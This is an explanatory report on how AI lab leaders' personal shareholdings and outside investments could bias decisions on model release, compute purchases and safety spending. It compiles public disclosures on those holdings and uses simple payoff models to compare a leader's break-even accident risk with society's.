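# Personal financial conflicts of interest among AI lab leaders and their effect on safety decisions

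## What a conflict of interest is, and which AI safety decisions it can touch

The few companies that train the most capable general AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, are called frontier AI developers, or labs. Their leaders decide when to release a new model to customers, how much computing power to buy and how much effort to spend on preventing harm. Many of these leaders hold shares or options in the lab, or in other companies that do business with it, so their decisions about safety can also affect their own wealth. Some of that wealth now has a daily market price because Anthropic became a publicly traded company on 19 November 2026, as Stokel-Walker reported in *As Anthropic Goes Public* (2026).

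AI labs worry about harms far larger than those at stake in most business decisions. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rules for dangerous AI capabilities, counts a harm as "severe" if it would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cause economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Ideally, the person who judges whether a model could contribute to such harm would have no financial stake in the answer, but at a lab that person often has one.

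### Conflict, bias and corruption

The standard definition of a conflict of interest comes from medicine. *Understanding financial conflicts of interest*, by the political theorist Dennis Thompson (*New England Journal of Medicine*, 1993), defines it as a set of conditions in which professional judgment about a primary interest "tends to be unduly influenced by a secondary interest" (quoted in Spevick, *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Biomedical Research*, 2003). Thompson's examples of a primary interest were a patient's welfare and the validity of research, and his example of a secondary interest was financial gain.

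In 2009, a committee of the Institute of Medicine, then the health arm of the US National Academies, adjusted the wording. Its chapter *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest* defines a conflict as a set of circumstances that creates a *risk* of undue influence. This definition settles a common argument, because it means a conflict exists whether or not the money has swayed anybody.

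Suppose a doctor owns shares in a small biotechnology firm and runs the clinical trial of its only drug. When a patient in the trial falls ill, the doctor must decide whether the drug was the cause. She has had a conflict of interest since she took on the trial, even if she judges every such case correctly. If the shares make her more inclined to conclude that the illness is unrelated to the drug, perhaps without her noticing, her judgment is biased. If the firm pays her to leave the illness out of the report and she does so, that is corruption. The National Academies committee treated actual distortion of judgment as a different kind of offence from the conflict itself, which may amount to malpractice, scientific misconduct or kickbacks and needs different procedures.

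People with a conflict of interest tend to answer that they would never let money affect their decisions, or that critics should judge the decisions and not the finances. The committee replied to the first argument that outsiders can rarely establish a motive, and that seriously trying to would be slow and intrusive. It replied to the second that decisions are just as hard to judge, because many are close calls with respectable reasons on either side, most of the people affected lack the knowledge to assess them, and the experts who could may learn enough only after the damage is done. That last point applies with some force to the release of an AI model.

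Secondary interests include ambition, recognition and loyalty to friends as well as money. A lab leader who badly wants to be first, for example, has a motive that would not appear in a share register. Rules concentrate on money because people can measure it and regulate it fairly, but the committee noted that money is not necessarily more corrupting than the other interests. There is nothing wrong with wanting money unless that interest outweighs the primary one in a professional decision.

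### Whose interest comes first at an AI lab

Having an interest is not enough to create a conflict of interest. *Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest*, an article on research ethics, links conflicts to people who make expert judgments on behalf of others and whose primary interest is the well-being of those who rely on them. The public relies on lab leaders in roughly this way, since few outsiders can test a model before its release. A lab leader's primary interest is the safety of the people the model may affect, including many who will never use it. The secondary interest is the leader's money, which may be in a stake in the lab or in an outside holding, meaning an investment in another company that trades with the lab or could gain from its decisions.

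For most business decisions, an executive's shares in the company do not create a conflict of interest. Companies pay executives in shares so that they will profit when the company does, and nobody objects when the head of a furniture chain gets richer by selling more sofas. This argument is weaker where a company has told the public that it will limit its own commercial conduct for the sake of safety, as the labs have, and weaker still where the company's legal form also supports such limits.

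Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and OpenAI's commercial business has been one since October 2025. Stokel-Walker explains that a public benefit corporation is a for-profit company with a legal duty to balance its shareholders' interests against a stated public mission and the interests of the people its activities affect. This duty is less strict than a doctor's, because in medicine it is nearly always clear in advance that the patient's welfare outranks the fee. A public benefit corporation may be doing its duty whether it releases a model or delays it at its shareholders' expense. That situation is closer to what the National Academies committee called a conflict of obligation, in which two legitimate duties conflict and neither is clearly more important.

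A leader's personal wealth should not affect how a lab weighs revenue against safety. But owning shares in the lab gives the leader a personal stake in that decision, usually in favor of revenue, although shareholders would also lose money if an accident sank the company. Whether the lab weighed revenue against safety reasonably is therefore a separate question from whether the person deciding had a financial stake in the outcome.

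### Three decisions

The decision to release a model gets the most attention. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and makes a recommendation. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision and accepts whatever risk remains. OpenAI's leadership also appoints the group's members and can decide without the group's participation, though the board may reverse the result. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the company's safety rules, make the "ultimate determination" on whether a risk assessment is adequate and on any release that follows from it. The board and a separate trust must also approve when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other companies' models already pose. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*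 (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared the published rules of twelve companies and found that in most cases the chief executive keeps substantial discretion over whether to release, without much challenge from the board.

Buying compute, the computing power used to train and run AI models, affects safety indirectly. The amount a lab buys limits how large a model it can train and how soon. A lab with a long contract also needs revenue to pay for it, which makes delaying a release more expensive. The choice of supplier matters because a leader may own part of the supplier. As at other large companies, the chief executive and finance staff would ordinarily negotiate such deals, and the board would approve the biggest. Safety rules barely cover these deals. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer reviews major contracts for consistency with the company's safety policy, but that review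 does not cover ownership interests.

The hardest decision to see from outside is how much staff, compute and time to give to safety work. At OpenAI, the same leadership that decides on release makes this decision. At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer oversees whether the safety policy gets sufficient resources, and the company publishes a roadmap of safety goals that it describes as "not hard commitments". According to the policy, the roadmap exists because safety work can conflict with immediate competitive and commercial priorities, and public goals help to get the work done anyway.

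Two news reports from August 2026 concern the compute and staff OpenAI devotes to safety. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) put the compute overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. The breach was a security incident involving OpenAI's models and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Compute used for monitoring cannot also serve paying customers or train the next system, so choosing an overhead of that size means a real commercial sacrifice. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covered a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. When even the team's existence is disputed, outsiders have little hope of telling whether it has enough staff.

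### Safety frameworks and the room they leave

OpenAI and Anthropic each govern release through a safety framework, which is a lab's published rules for testing its models and for the safeguards it needs before development or release continues. Under most of these rules, if tests show that a model has reached a certain level of capability, such as giving a novice meaningful help in making a known biological weapon, the lab must have certain protections in place before it goes further. OpenAI's framework has two levels, "High", which requires safeguards before release, and "Critical", which requires them during development as well. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* placed the Astra model at the Critical level for cybersecurity, the first model the company had put there.

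The wording of safety frameworks mostly leaves the decision to a lab's leaders, though a framework could in principle take it away from them. OpenAI decides whether a model has crossed a threshold by combining test results with "holistic judgment". Its safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk, with no figure for what is sufficient. It may also relax its requirements if a rival releases a comparably dangerous system without comparable protections, provided it says so publicly and stays more protective than the rival. Stelling and colleagues found phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" attached to steps as serious as pausing development. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they will tolerate in terms an outsider could verify. Overall scores ranged from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for Cohere, a Canadian developer. The scores compare published text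 with practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and a lab's conduct may be better or worse than its documents.

Some of the vagueness reflects the state of the science. In a February entry in its log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) conceded that it was getting harder to rule out that a model had reached its threshold for automating AI research, and that doing so took assessments "more subjective than we would like". There is also a reasonable case for flexibility because, as Stelling and colleagues acknowledge, a rigid promise can distort the risk assessment that would trigger it. Rigid promises also do not always last. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that the first version of Anthropic's policy committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before the next capability level. The February 2026 rewrite removed the company's unilateral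 commitments to pause.

Loose wording is therefore no evidence that money has shaped a decision. OpenAI had discretion over the Astra designation and made the costly choice, which obliged it to build stronger safeguards. But discretion does affect how serious a conflict is. The National Academies committee assessed conflicts by the likelihood of undue influence and the seriousness of the possible harm. The likelihood depends on the value of the financial interest, the length and closeness of the relationship, and the person's discretion. The seriousness depends on the importance of the primary interest, how far the consequences spread, and whether anyone independent holds the person to account. A chief executive with a large stake in the lab, deciding on a model at the Critical level under a framework that relies on holistic judgment, would rate high on nearly every count.

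### Remedies, and where the evidence comes from

Four remedies are available. Disclosure means telling the people affected, or the public, that the interest exists and how large it is. Recusal means the leader keeps the interest but stays out of the particular decision. Divestment means selling the interest or giving it away. The fourth remedy is to transfer the decision permanently to people who have no money at stake in the outcome.

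Most of what is known about how such remedies work comes from medicine, where journals began to take the problem seriously in the 1980s. So many doctors and researchers have ties to drug and device companies that studies can compare them with those who have none, across large numbers of prescriptions and trials. The Institute of Medicine's *Conflict of Interest in Medical Research, Education, and Practice* (2009) is a book-length review of ties to industry in research, teaching and patient care. AI labs offer no comparable body of evidence, because a few people make a few very large decisions, often with more money at stake than any ordinary doctor has.

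A director, auditor, official or journalist dealing with a conflict at a lab can start by finding out what the leader owns, then estimate how much the decision at hand is worth to that person, which may be much less than the total value of the holding. The medical evidence gives a rough sense of how far money shifts judgment, and research on self-deception helps explain why the person concerned seldom notices. The next steps are to search the lab's record for signs of bias and then choose a remedy. The right remedy depends on the earlier findings, because a rule that works for a small outside holding may do nothing about a founder's stake in the lab.

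## Finding out what AI lab leaders own

No public register lists what the leaders of AI labs own. An inventory has to be compiled from documents that companies, courts and charities produce for other purposes, and each kind of document has gaps. For every interest, the inventory should give its form (shares, options, part of a fund), the legal holder, the date on which the holder can sell, and the price and date used for any valuation. It should also record who votes the shares, because someone can control shares without profiting from them.

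### Anthropic's prospectus

Before a US company sells shares to the public, it files a prospectus with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the stock market regulator, showing how much of the company its directors, top executives and largest shareholders own. The share counts below are as of 30 September and come from the prospectus Anthropic filed on 26 October 2026, as reported by Lichtenberg (2026) in *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*. Each co-founder then sold about 3.38 million shares in the November listing for some $280 million, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *Here's who's getting the richest from Anthropic's $81 billion IPO*. The values below are for the remaining shares, at the listing price of $83 and at the $114.44 reported for the morning of 4 December by the Chinese business newspaper 每日经济新闻 (2026) in *Anthropic股价盘中创上市新高后迅速转跌 跌幅扩大至5.5%*.

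| Co-founder | Role | Shares, 30 September | Value at $83 | Value at $114.44 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tom Brown | Chief compute officer | 244.2 million | $20.0 billion | $27.6 billion |
| Chris Olah | Interpretability research lead | 242.9 million | $19.9 billion | $27.4 billion |
| Jared Kaplan | Chief science officer | 242.4 million | $19.8 billion | $27.3 billion |
| Jack Clark | Head of the Anthropic Institute | 242.3 million | $19.8 billion | $27.3 billion |
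| Daniela Amodei | President and board chair | 241.4 million | $19.8 billion | $27.2 billion |
| Dario Amodei | Chief executive | 240.6 million | $19.7 billion | $27.2 billion |
| Sam McCandlish | Chief architect | 231.8 million | $19.0 billion | $26.1 billion |

CBS News' *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are worth about $20 billion each* (2026) also gives a figure of about $20 billion each at the listing price. Quiroz-Gutierrez gives a range of 237 to 241 million shares each for the seven after the sale. That range fits six of them, but subtraction leaves McCandlish with about 228 million.

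Lichtenberg puts each stake at about 1.4% of the company, assuming that every outstanding option and convertible note turns into shares, for a total of about 16.9 billion. Cameron (2026), in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO*, reports a first-day close of $97.17 and a company value of $1.27 trillion, which implies that about 13 billion shares currently exist and that each stake is roughly 1.8%. Both percentages are right, so an inventory that gives one should state which share count it uses.

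The dollar values go out of date much faster than the share counts. On 4 December the share price reached a record $124.17 and had dropped to $114.44 by 9:47 a.m., which reduced the paper value of Dario Amodei's holding by about $2.3 billion. With an exact share count, anyone can recalculate the value on any day. The co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their stock, but the pledges are not legally binding, so the full amount belongs in the inventory for now.

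The ownership table also omits promised shares that will not vest, meaning become the holder's own, within 60 days. Gerut (2026), in *Anthropic's 7 cofounders are splitting $200 billion almost evenly*, draws on the prospectus's pay tables to report that in 2026 Anthropic granted Dario and Daniela Amodei each about 1.4 million options and about 2.9 million restricted stock units, which are promises of shares. The units vest quarterly over several years, as long as the two stay at the company. The ownership table counts only 639,500 units per person, so it omits at least 2.3 million each, worth about $190 million at the listing price. That is small beside $20 billion, though it would be most executives' largest holding. The pay tables cover only the two Amodeis, because Anthropic does not count the other five cofounders as executive officers. Gerut infers from matching figures that the five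 received the same grants.

The table omits Benjamin Mann, who has worked at Anthropic since its founding and whom many people call a co-founder. It also omits ordinary employees, who together held about 1.8 billion options and 1.1 billion other share awards. Cameron cites an outside estimate that up to 2,800 of the company's roughly 5,300 employees hold more than $10 million each. The people who test models and write the risk reports are presumably among them, so a chief executive's safety advisers may also have a conflict of interest, but readers can't tell from the prospectus how large each person's conflict is.

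Votes need a separate entry. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the co-founders jointly own a company that holds a single special share, which carries 50.1% of the shareholder vote and no right to money. The share has no vote on the majority of board seats, which Anthropic's separate trust fills. Dario Amodei also votes 4.6 million shares that now belong to donor-advised funds, which are accounts at charities from which a donor recommends grants. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, traced this voting arrangement to contracts attached to the prospectus, and such attachments are worth reading for any lab that goes public. These 4.6 million shares add to Amodei's influence but not to his wealth, so Lichtenberg leaves them out of the 240.6 million.

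### OpenAI's court record

OpenAI has not gone public and has no prospectus. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, has ruled out a listing in 2026 (Dina, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI will put its mission before its share price*). Much of what outsiders know about its leaders' finances came out by accident in the spring of 2026. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs a rival lab, had sued the company, Altman and its president, Greg Brockman, over OpenAI's change from a nonprofit to a commercial business.

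Brockman testified on 4 May that his stake in OpenAI was worth nearly $30 billion and that he had not invested any of his own money, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI president discloses his stake in the company is worth $30B* (2026). That would be about 3.5% of the company at its $852 billion valuation. The figure was new to the public but imprecise. According to Quartz (2026), Brockman first acknowledged more than $20 billion and, when pressed, agreed that the value was "closer to $30 billion". Press accounts of the testimony give no share count or vesting schedule, so outsiders cannot update the figure as they can for Anthropic's founders.

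Altman told the court that he has no direct equity in OpenAI. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk* reported that he has an indirect interest through Y Combinator, the startup investor he once ran. In an interview published in October, he called this interest a "tiny, tiny sliver of exposure".

Altman has almost no stake in OpenAI, the lab he runs, but he has invested in companies that have done business with it. On 12 May Musk's lawyer showed the court a list of nine. Reuters' *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies* (2026) gives the values of his holdings at 31 December 2025. The largest was in Helion, which is trying to build a nuclear fusion plant. GeekWire puts this stake at about a third of the company and $1.65 billion. Altman also had $633 million in Stripe, which makes financial software, $258 million in the anti-aging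 company Retro Biosciences and $3.2 million in the chip maker Cerebras. The list also included four smaller technology and drug companies, and Reddit, though he had sold his Reddit shares by the end of 2025. The three largest holdings add up to about $2.5 billion, well over half of his whole fortune, which *Forbes* estimates at $4 billion.

The value of Altman's Helion stake is the least certain figure on the list. Helion has no revenue and its shares do not trade, so its valuation depends on what the last investors agreed to pay. Reuters gives a valuation of $5.4 billion. Business Today's *Sam Altman's outside bets raise fresh conflict questions as OpenAI nears IPO* (2026), which summarizes a *Wall Street Journal* investigation, reported in April that Helion was seeking new money at a valuation of $15 billion. At that valuation, Altman's shares would be worth about $4.6 billion, which is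 more than *Forbes*'s estimate of his total net worth.

The list also covers only companies that had already done business with OpenAI. Altman has stakes in hundreds of startups, according to Business Today, and any of them could become a supplier or customer later.

A lab leader's outside holding sometimes appears in the filings of the company they invested in. When Reddit was preparing to go public in early 2024, two years before the trial, Fortune (2024) reported that entities connected to Altman owned 8.7% of it, more than twice the share of Reddit's co-founder Steve Huffman. But ownership tables generally list outside investors only if they hold more than 5%, so checking them reveals large stakes in small companies and misses most others, such as a $3.2 million interest in a chip maker.

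### Spouses, family funds and ties between leaders

Wealthy people often hold investments through trusts or through a family office, a private firm that manages one family's money, so a search under a leader's own name may find very little. Business Today reports that Altman's husband had invested in the rocket maker Stoke Space through Hydrazine, the couple's family office, and that the *Journal* was the first to report this. In the summer of 2025, Altman had approached Stoke about a partnership with OpenAI that included building data centers in space. GeekWire describes the investment as Altman's own, made through his family office. The difference hardly matters for a conflict of interest, since a couple usually shares the gain, but a board that asked Altman only what he owns could get an honest answer that omits Stoke.

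Anthropic's prospectus handles one such case well. Daniela Amodei's total includes about 264,500 options and stock units that belong to her spouse.

An inventory should also cover what leaders owe. Altman has pledged startup shares as collateral for a JPMorgan credit line and invested the borrowed money, according to Business Today. A list of holdings at market value does not show such loans. If the collateral falls in value, the borrower may have to repay or pledge more. A fall in one company's value can therefore hurt a leader more than the size of the stake suggests.

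Leaders can also have financial ties to each other. Khaleej Times' *OpenAI co-founder discloses nearly $30 billion stake, financial ties to Altman* (2026) reported from the trial that in 2017 Altman gave Brockman a share in Altman's family office, then worth $10 million. The head of Musk's family office wrote in an email that Brockman would have "a greater allegiance to Sam as a result of this arrangement". Asked in court whether he was loyal to Altman, Brockman answered, "I don't know I would say it quite like that." The email is one outsider's guess about a motive, and Musk later had good reason to use it, but it shows that people close to OpenAI saw the tie as a possible problem nine years before it became public.

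Brockman also told the court that he had shares in Cerebras and Helion, and that he had owned the Cerebras shares at various times when OpenAI was discussing buying the chip maker. Sorting an inventory by company as well as by person helps show when leaders share a conflict. OpenAI's chief executive and president, for example, would both be listed under Helion, so if one stepped aside from a decision about it, the other would not be a neutral substitute.

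US nonprofits file a yearly tax return, Form 990, that lists their officers' pay and certain transactions with insiders, but not the officers' private investments. Such a return can establish a fact like Altman's salary, which Business Today gives as $66,000 for 2024, but that figure alone would suggest he has almost no financial interest in his work. A charity that runs donor-advised funds reports totals for them, but not which donor's account holds which shares.

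A charity can also have a large financial interest of its own. OpenAI said in May that its nonprofit's stake in the company was worth about $200 billion, according to Quartz. That stake creates an institutional conflict of interest, which arises from what an organization owns, even if none of the nonprofit's directors personally has a stake in the company.

### Elon Musk, and labs inside larger companies

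Musk's lab, xAI, is now a unit of his rocket company SpaceX, which went public in June 2026. *SEC文件揭晓马斯克SpaceX(SPCX.US)持股家底* (金融界, 2026) reports that an SEC filing showed him with about 6.42 billion SpaceX shares at 30 June, or 48.4% of the company, and more than 85% of the votes. *Elon Musk's SpaceX stake valued at nearly $907 billion after IPO* (Chowdhury, 2026) adds that some of the shares still had vesting conditions, as Musk pointed out. Gerut reports that SpaceX granted him 1.3 billion restricted shares in two awards in the months before the listing. If the 6.42 billion includes them, he has yet to earn about a fifth of his holding.

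One of those awards pays out only if SpaceX reaches certain market values and builds data centers in space. Most stakes in a lab reward a leader for anything that raises its value, but this award gives Musk a reason to prefer a particular way of supplying compute, an incentive that his ownership percentage doesn't show.

Musk also owned just under 20% of the carmaker Tesla in June and can earn more shares under an award from the fall of 2025. Some of its milestones would count as met if another company bought Tesla, and investors have speculated that SpaceX might do so.

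The $907 billion covers rockets and satellites as well as AI, and the filing does not separate them, so the figure is little help in estimating how much Musk would gain or lose from a single xAI model. The same problem arises with Meta, with Google DeepMind, which belongs to Alphabet, and with Microsoft AI. These parent companies are public, and each publishes an ownership table like the one in a prospectus in the annual proxy statement it sends shareholders before their yearly meeting. Meta's table should include Mark Zuckerberg because he is its chief executive and controlling shareholder. Demis Hassabis at Google DeepMind and Mustafa Suleyman at Microsoft AI run divisions, and a parent's table covers a division head only if he is also a director or one of the few executives whose pay the parent must publish. If a name is missing, readers cannot tell from the table how much that person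 owns.

### What OpenAI's board did not know in 2023

When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, it said he had not been "consistently candid" with it. According to Business Today's summary of the *Journal* report, directors at the time were uneasy about how little they knew of his startup investments. Some who voted to remove him felt that, without proper disclosures, they could not tell how he might gain from deals he was making for OpenAI.

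In a letter to Altman on 8 May, the House Oversight Committee (2026) said this was why the board asked him to leave. Business Today's summary doesn't support a claim that strong, and the committee's source is the same *Journal* article, so the letter is not independent evidence.

Former OpenAI director Helen Toner said on a podcast in May 2024 that Altman had not told the board he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund while he claimed to have no financial interest in OpenAI, as Fortune (2024) reported. He had given up control of the fund in April 2024. Toner has an interest in defending the board's decision to fire Altman, and a person can legally own a fund without profiting from it. But directors cannot ask whether their chief executive profits from a fund if they do not know he owns it.

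None of this shows that an investment changed any of Altman's decisions, but the board could not have found out whether one had. The statement "I have no equity in OpenAI" covers only a stake in the lab, and nearly all of Altman's known interests were outside it.

Directors are better placed than outsiders to find out what a lab's leaders own because they can require answers. A board should ask for every holding, including those of spouses, trusts and family funds, along with loans and promised shares. It should then compare these itself with a list of current and likely suppliers, customers and acquisition targets. If the chief executive reports only what seems relevant, the person with the conflict decides what counts as a conflict. The board also has to repeat the check before each large deal, because a startup that had nothing to do with OpenAI in January may be negotiating with it by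 July, as Stoke was.

After Altman returned, a new board adopted stricter conflict-of-interest rules and set up an audit committee to review conflicts, but it never published the details. The House committee has asked for OpenAI's conflict-of-interest policies going back to 2015.

The table below shows which of the three decisions each main interest is relevant to. A stake in the lab is relevant to all three, because decisions about release, compute and safety spending each affect the lab's value. An outside holding is usually relevant only to the decision that brings that company business. For chip and energy companies, that is the purchase of compute.

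| Person | Interest | Source | Date | Decisions it touches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's seven co-founders | About 228–241 million shares each, worth $26–28 billion | Prospectus (Lichtenberg); share price (每日经济新闻) | Shares after November 2026 sale; price 4 December 2026 | All three |
| Dario and Daniela Amodei | At least 2.3 million further stock units each | Prospectus pay tables (Gerut) | October 2026 | All three |
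| Greg Brockman | OpenAI stake, nearly $30 billion | Testimony (Associated Press) | 4 May 2026 | All three |
| Greg Brockman | Shares in Cerebras and Helion; part of Altman's family fund ($10 million in 2017) | Testimony (Khaleej Times) | 4 May 2026 | Compute |
| Sam Altman | Helion, about $1.65 billion; Cerebras, $3.2 million | Court exhibit (Reuters, GeekWire) | 31 December 2025 | Compute |
| Sam Altman | Stripe, $633 million; Retro Biosciences, $258 million | Court exhibit (Reuters) | 31 December 2025 | None directly |
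| Sam Altman and husband | Stoke Space, through the family office | Press investigation (Business Today) | April 2026 | Compute |
| Elon Musk | 48.4% of SpaceX, nearly $907 billion | SEC filing (金融界, Chowdhury) | Shares 30 June 2026; value August 2026 | All three |
| Elon Musk | Share award that requires data centers in space | Press report (Gerut) | October 2026 | Compute |

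## Working out what a decision is worth to the person who makes it

Usually only part of a leader's wealth depends on any one decision, so a chief executive with $14 billion in a lab would gain less than that by releasing a model early. A simple payoff model gives a better estimate by comparing what she would gain if the decision goes well with what she would lose if it goes badly. The numbers in the models below are invented, except those with a named source. Nobody can reliably estimate the accident risk of a real release, so the useful results are which inputs matter and the direction of their effects.

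### Releasing a model three months early

Suppose a lab is worth $1 trillion and its chief executive owns 1.4% of it, or $14 billion. (Lichtenberg calculated roughly this percentage for each Anthropic co-founder.) If she releases a new model now instead of testing it for another three months, the lab's value rises by 2%, or $20 billion, and her stake gains $280 million. There is also some chance of an accident that the extra testing would have prevented. The accident would make the lab worthless and do $10 trillion of harm to other people.

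At an accident risk of 1%, she has a 99% chance of gaining $280 million and a 1% chance of losing $14 billion, so on average she gains about $137 million. Society has a 99% chance of gaining $20 billion and a 1% chance of losing $11 trillion (including the lab itself), so on average it loses about $90 billion.

The break-even risk is the level at which the average gain is zero. Call the leader's share of the lab s, the proportional gain in the lab's value g, and the accident risk p. Taking the lab's value as 1, the leader breaks even when

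s × g × (1 − p) = s × p

Her share appears on both sides, so it cancels, leaving p = g ÷ (1 + g). With a gain of 2%, p is 0.02 ÷ 1.02, or about 2%. For society, the loss also includes the harm to others, which is h times the lab's value. The break-even risk is then g ÷ (1 + g + h). With h = 10, that is 0.02 ÷ 11.02, or about 0.18%.

A leader with a tenth of the stake would therefore have the same 2% threshold. At a 1% risk she would expect to gain about $14 million instead of $137 million, and an employee with $10 million in shares would expect to gain about $98,000. A larger stake strengthens the temptation to release at that risk, but it does not make anyone willing to accept a higher risk. Cutting a leader's stake would weaken the temptation without bringing her threshold closer to society's. Ordinary shareholders have the same threshold, so a board that acted only for them would be no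 more cautious than the leader.

### Harm that falls on other people

The leader breaks even at a 2% risk and society at 0.18%, and the whole gap comes from the $10 trillion of harm to others.

Making the lab liable for the damage would not help in this example, because the accident already wipes out everything the lab has. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, showed that someone with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 as if it were $30,000. In his larger example, an electric utility builds a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses, because the utility can lose only its own $100 million. Banks had a similar problem before the 2008 financial crisis. Bebchuk and Spamann (2010), in *Regulating Bankers' Pay*, pointed out that bank executives shared in the gains to ordinary shareholders but not in the losses to bondholders, depositors and taxpayers.

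There may be nobody left to sue after the worst accidents, so *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a game-theory paper, proposes a penalty that applies earlier, for example when a company deploys a system without independent safety certification. In the invented example, charging the lab about $18 billion for skipping the tests would lower the leader's threshold to 0.18%. The charge must be that large to remove nearly all of the $20 billion gain.

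Liability does more to deter smaller accidents. Trout (2025), who works for an AI insurance company, concluded in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that giants such as Microsoft and Alphabet could pay a $20 billion claim, but that several startups, possibly including Anthropic, could not. Anthropic now has about $131 billion on hand, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

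The calculation understates the case for early release because it counts the lab's $20 billion as society's only gain. Customers would also have a better AI model three months sooner. If that were worth $200 billion to them, society's threshold would rise to about 2% and match the leader's, since outsiders would stand to gain, as well as lose, ten times as much as the lab. A leader could reasonably defend an early release on these grounds, and a director can ask for the estimate behind the argument.

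Even a very large benefit justifies only a limited risk of extinction. *The Economics of p(doom)*, also from 2025, calculated how much risk a benevolent planner should accept in exchange for AI that raised economic growth to 30% a year. In one scenario, with a 0.003% risk of immediate extinction, the planner should go ahead only if the chance of a fatal loss of control 50 years later is below 1.2%. Getting one model three months earlier is worth far less than decades of such growth, so a threshold well under 1% does not look extreme.

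### Selling before the harm appears

A leader may be able to sell shares before anyone knows whether the model was safe. If she sells half her stake at the higher price before any harm appears, she keeps $7.14 billion even if there is an accident. The accident risk at which early release becomes unprofitable for her then doubles to about 4% (0.02 ÷ 0.51). If she could sell her whole stake in time, early release would be profitable for her at any accident risk.

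The threshold depends heavily on how much of the stake is sold, and selling 1% would barely move it. Restrictions on selling can keep the amount sold low, provided they last longer than the harm takes to appear. Some harms may take years to appear, and Trout cites research on dangerous technologies that found managers tend to stay in their jobs for only a few years and must satisfy investors every quarter. Both make it hard to prioritize preventing very rare accidents.

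### A leader who fears ruin

There is a serious argument that owning a large share of the lab makes a leader more careful. In *The Skin In The Game Heuristic for Protection Against Tail Events*, Taleb and Sandis (2013) argue generally for exposing people to the risks they impose on others. They add that this exposure removes reckless risk-takers from the system, because their own bets ruin them. Removing a reckless leader after an accident that does $10 trillion of harm would be too late, but greater care might still prevent the accident.

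The model has so far treated every dollar as equally valuable to the leader, but few people feel that way about losing nearly everything. Economists often account for this with logarithmic utility, under which equal percentage changes in wealth matter equally. Going from $1 million to $2 million is then worth as much to a person as going from $1 billion to $2 billion.

Suppose the leader has $1 billion outside the lab as well as her $14 billion in it. A successful early release raises her wealth from $15 billion to $15.28 billion, a gain of less than 2%. An accident leaves her with $1 billion, and she would need to double her money almost four times to recover. In billions of dollars, she breaks even when

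ln 15 = (1 − p) × ln 15.28 + p × ln 1

Since ln 1 is zero, p is about 0.7%. She would now accept just over a third of the risk she would have accepted before, but that is still nearly four times what society would accept.

Her other wealth now affects the threshold. If she has $100 billion elsewhere, the same $14 billion stake gives a threshold of about 1.8%, because losing the stake would not ruin her. If she has only $1 million elsewhere, the threshold falls to about 0.21%, still slightly above society's. This is one reason to list a leader's outside holdings even when none of them does business with the lab.

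Other economic models support the idea that fear of ruin can restrain people. *A note on judgment proofness and risk aversion* (Friehe, 2007) showed that some risk-averse people who could not pay for the harm they might cause would spend more on precautions than some who could. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) modeled two AI companies whose profits both end if disaster strikes. Self-interest stops the companies from racing each other only when the risk is high enough. Because they care only about their own profits, a risk too small to restrain them could still be far too large for everyone else.

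Logarithmic utility may also overstate how much a billionaire fears loss, since someone who falls from $15 billion to $1 billion can still buy almost anything. And the protection weakens quickly once the leader can sell, as the table shows.

| Share of stake sold before harm appears | Threshold on money alone | Threshold with logarithmic utility |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 0.7% |
| Half | 4% | 3% |
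| 90% | 20% | 19% |

Society's threshold is 0.18% in every row. Diversifying is sensible for anyone with nearly all their money in one company, but here it makes the leader less afraid of an accident.

### Harms the company would survive

Fear of ruin does not deter a leader from risking accidents that would not ruin her. Suppose the early release might lead to a wave of fraud that costs the public $200 billion and the lab $10 billion in legal fees and repairs. The release still adds $20 billion to the lab's value before those costs. Even if the fraud is certain, the lab comes out $10 billion ahead and the leader $140 million ahead, so she gains at any level of risk. This is also true under logarithmic utility, because she ends up richer whether or not the fraud happens. For society, the release is worthwhile only if the risk of fraud is below about 10%.

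If the fraud cost the lab $100 billion instead, the leader would have something to lose, and her threshold would be 20% on money alone. With logarithmic utility it would be 19%, so her fear of ruin barely changes the threshold.

Trout argues that competition pushes labs to fix frequent failures such as fabricated answers, because those failures cost them sales. Harms to people who aren't customers may not create the same pressure. If someone receives a fraudulent phone call made with a lab's model but has never been the lab's customer, the lab doesn't lose that person's subscription.

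Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, makes a related criticism, that the company's prospectus covers many kinds of harm but treats them as possible losses to Anthropic. Chakravorti's examples of people AI has already harmed include someone in the Netherlands whom a fraud-detection algorithm wrongly flagged and a Kenyan worker who had to label traumatic material. The focus on Anthropic's losses is not surprising, since a prospectus exists to warn investors, but it means that a director who relies on the risk section will see roughly the same losses as a shareholder would.

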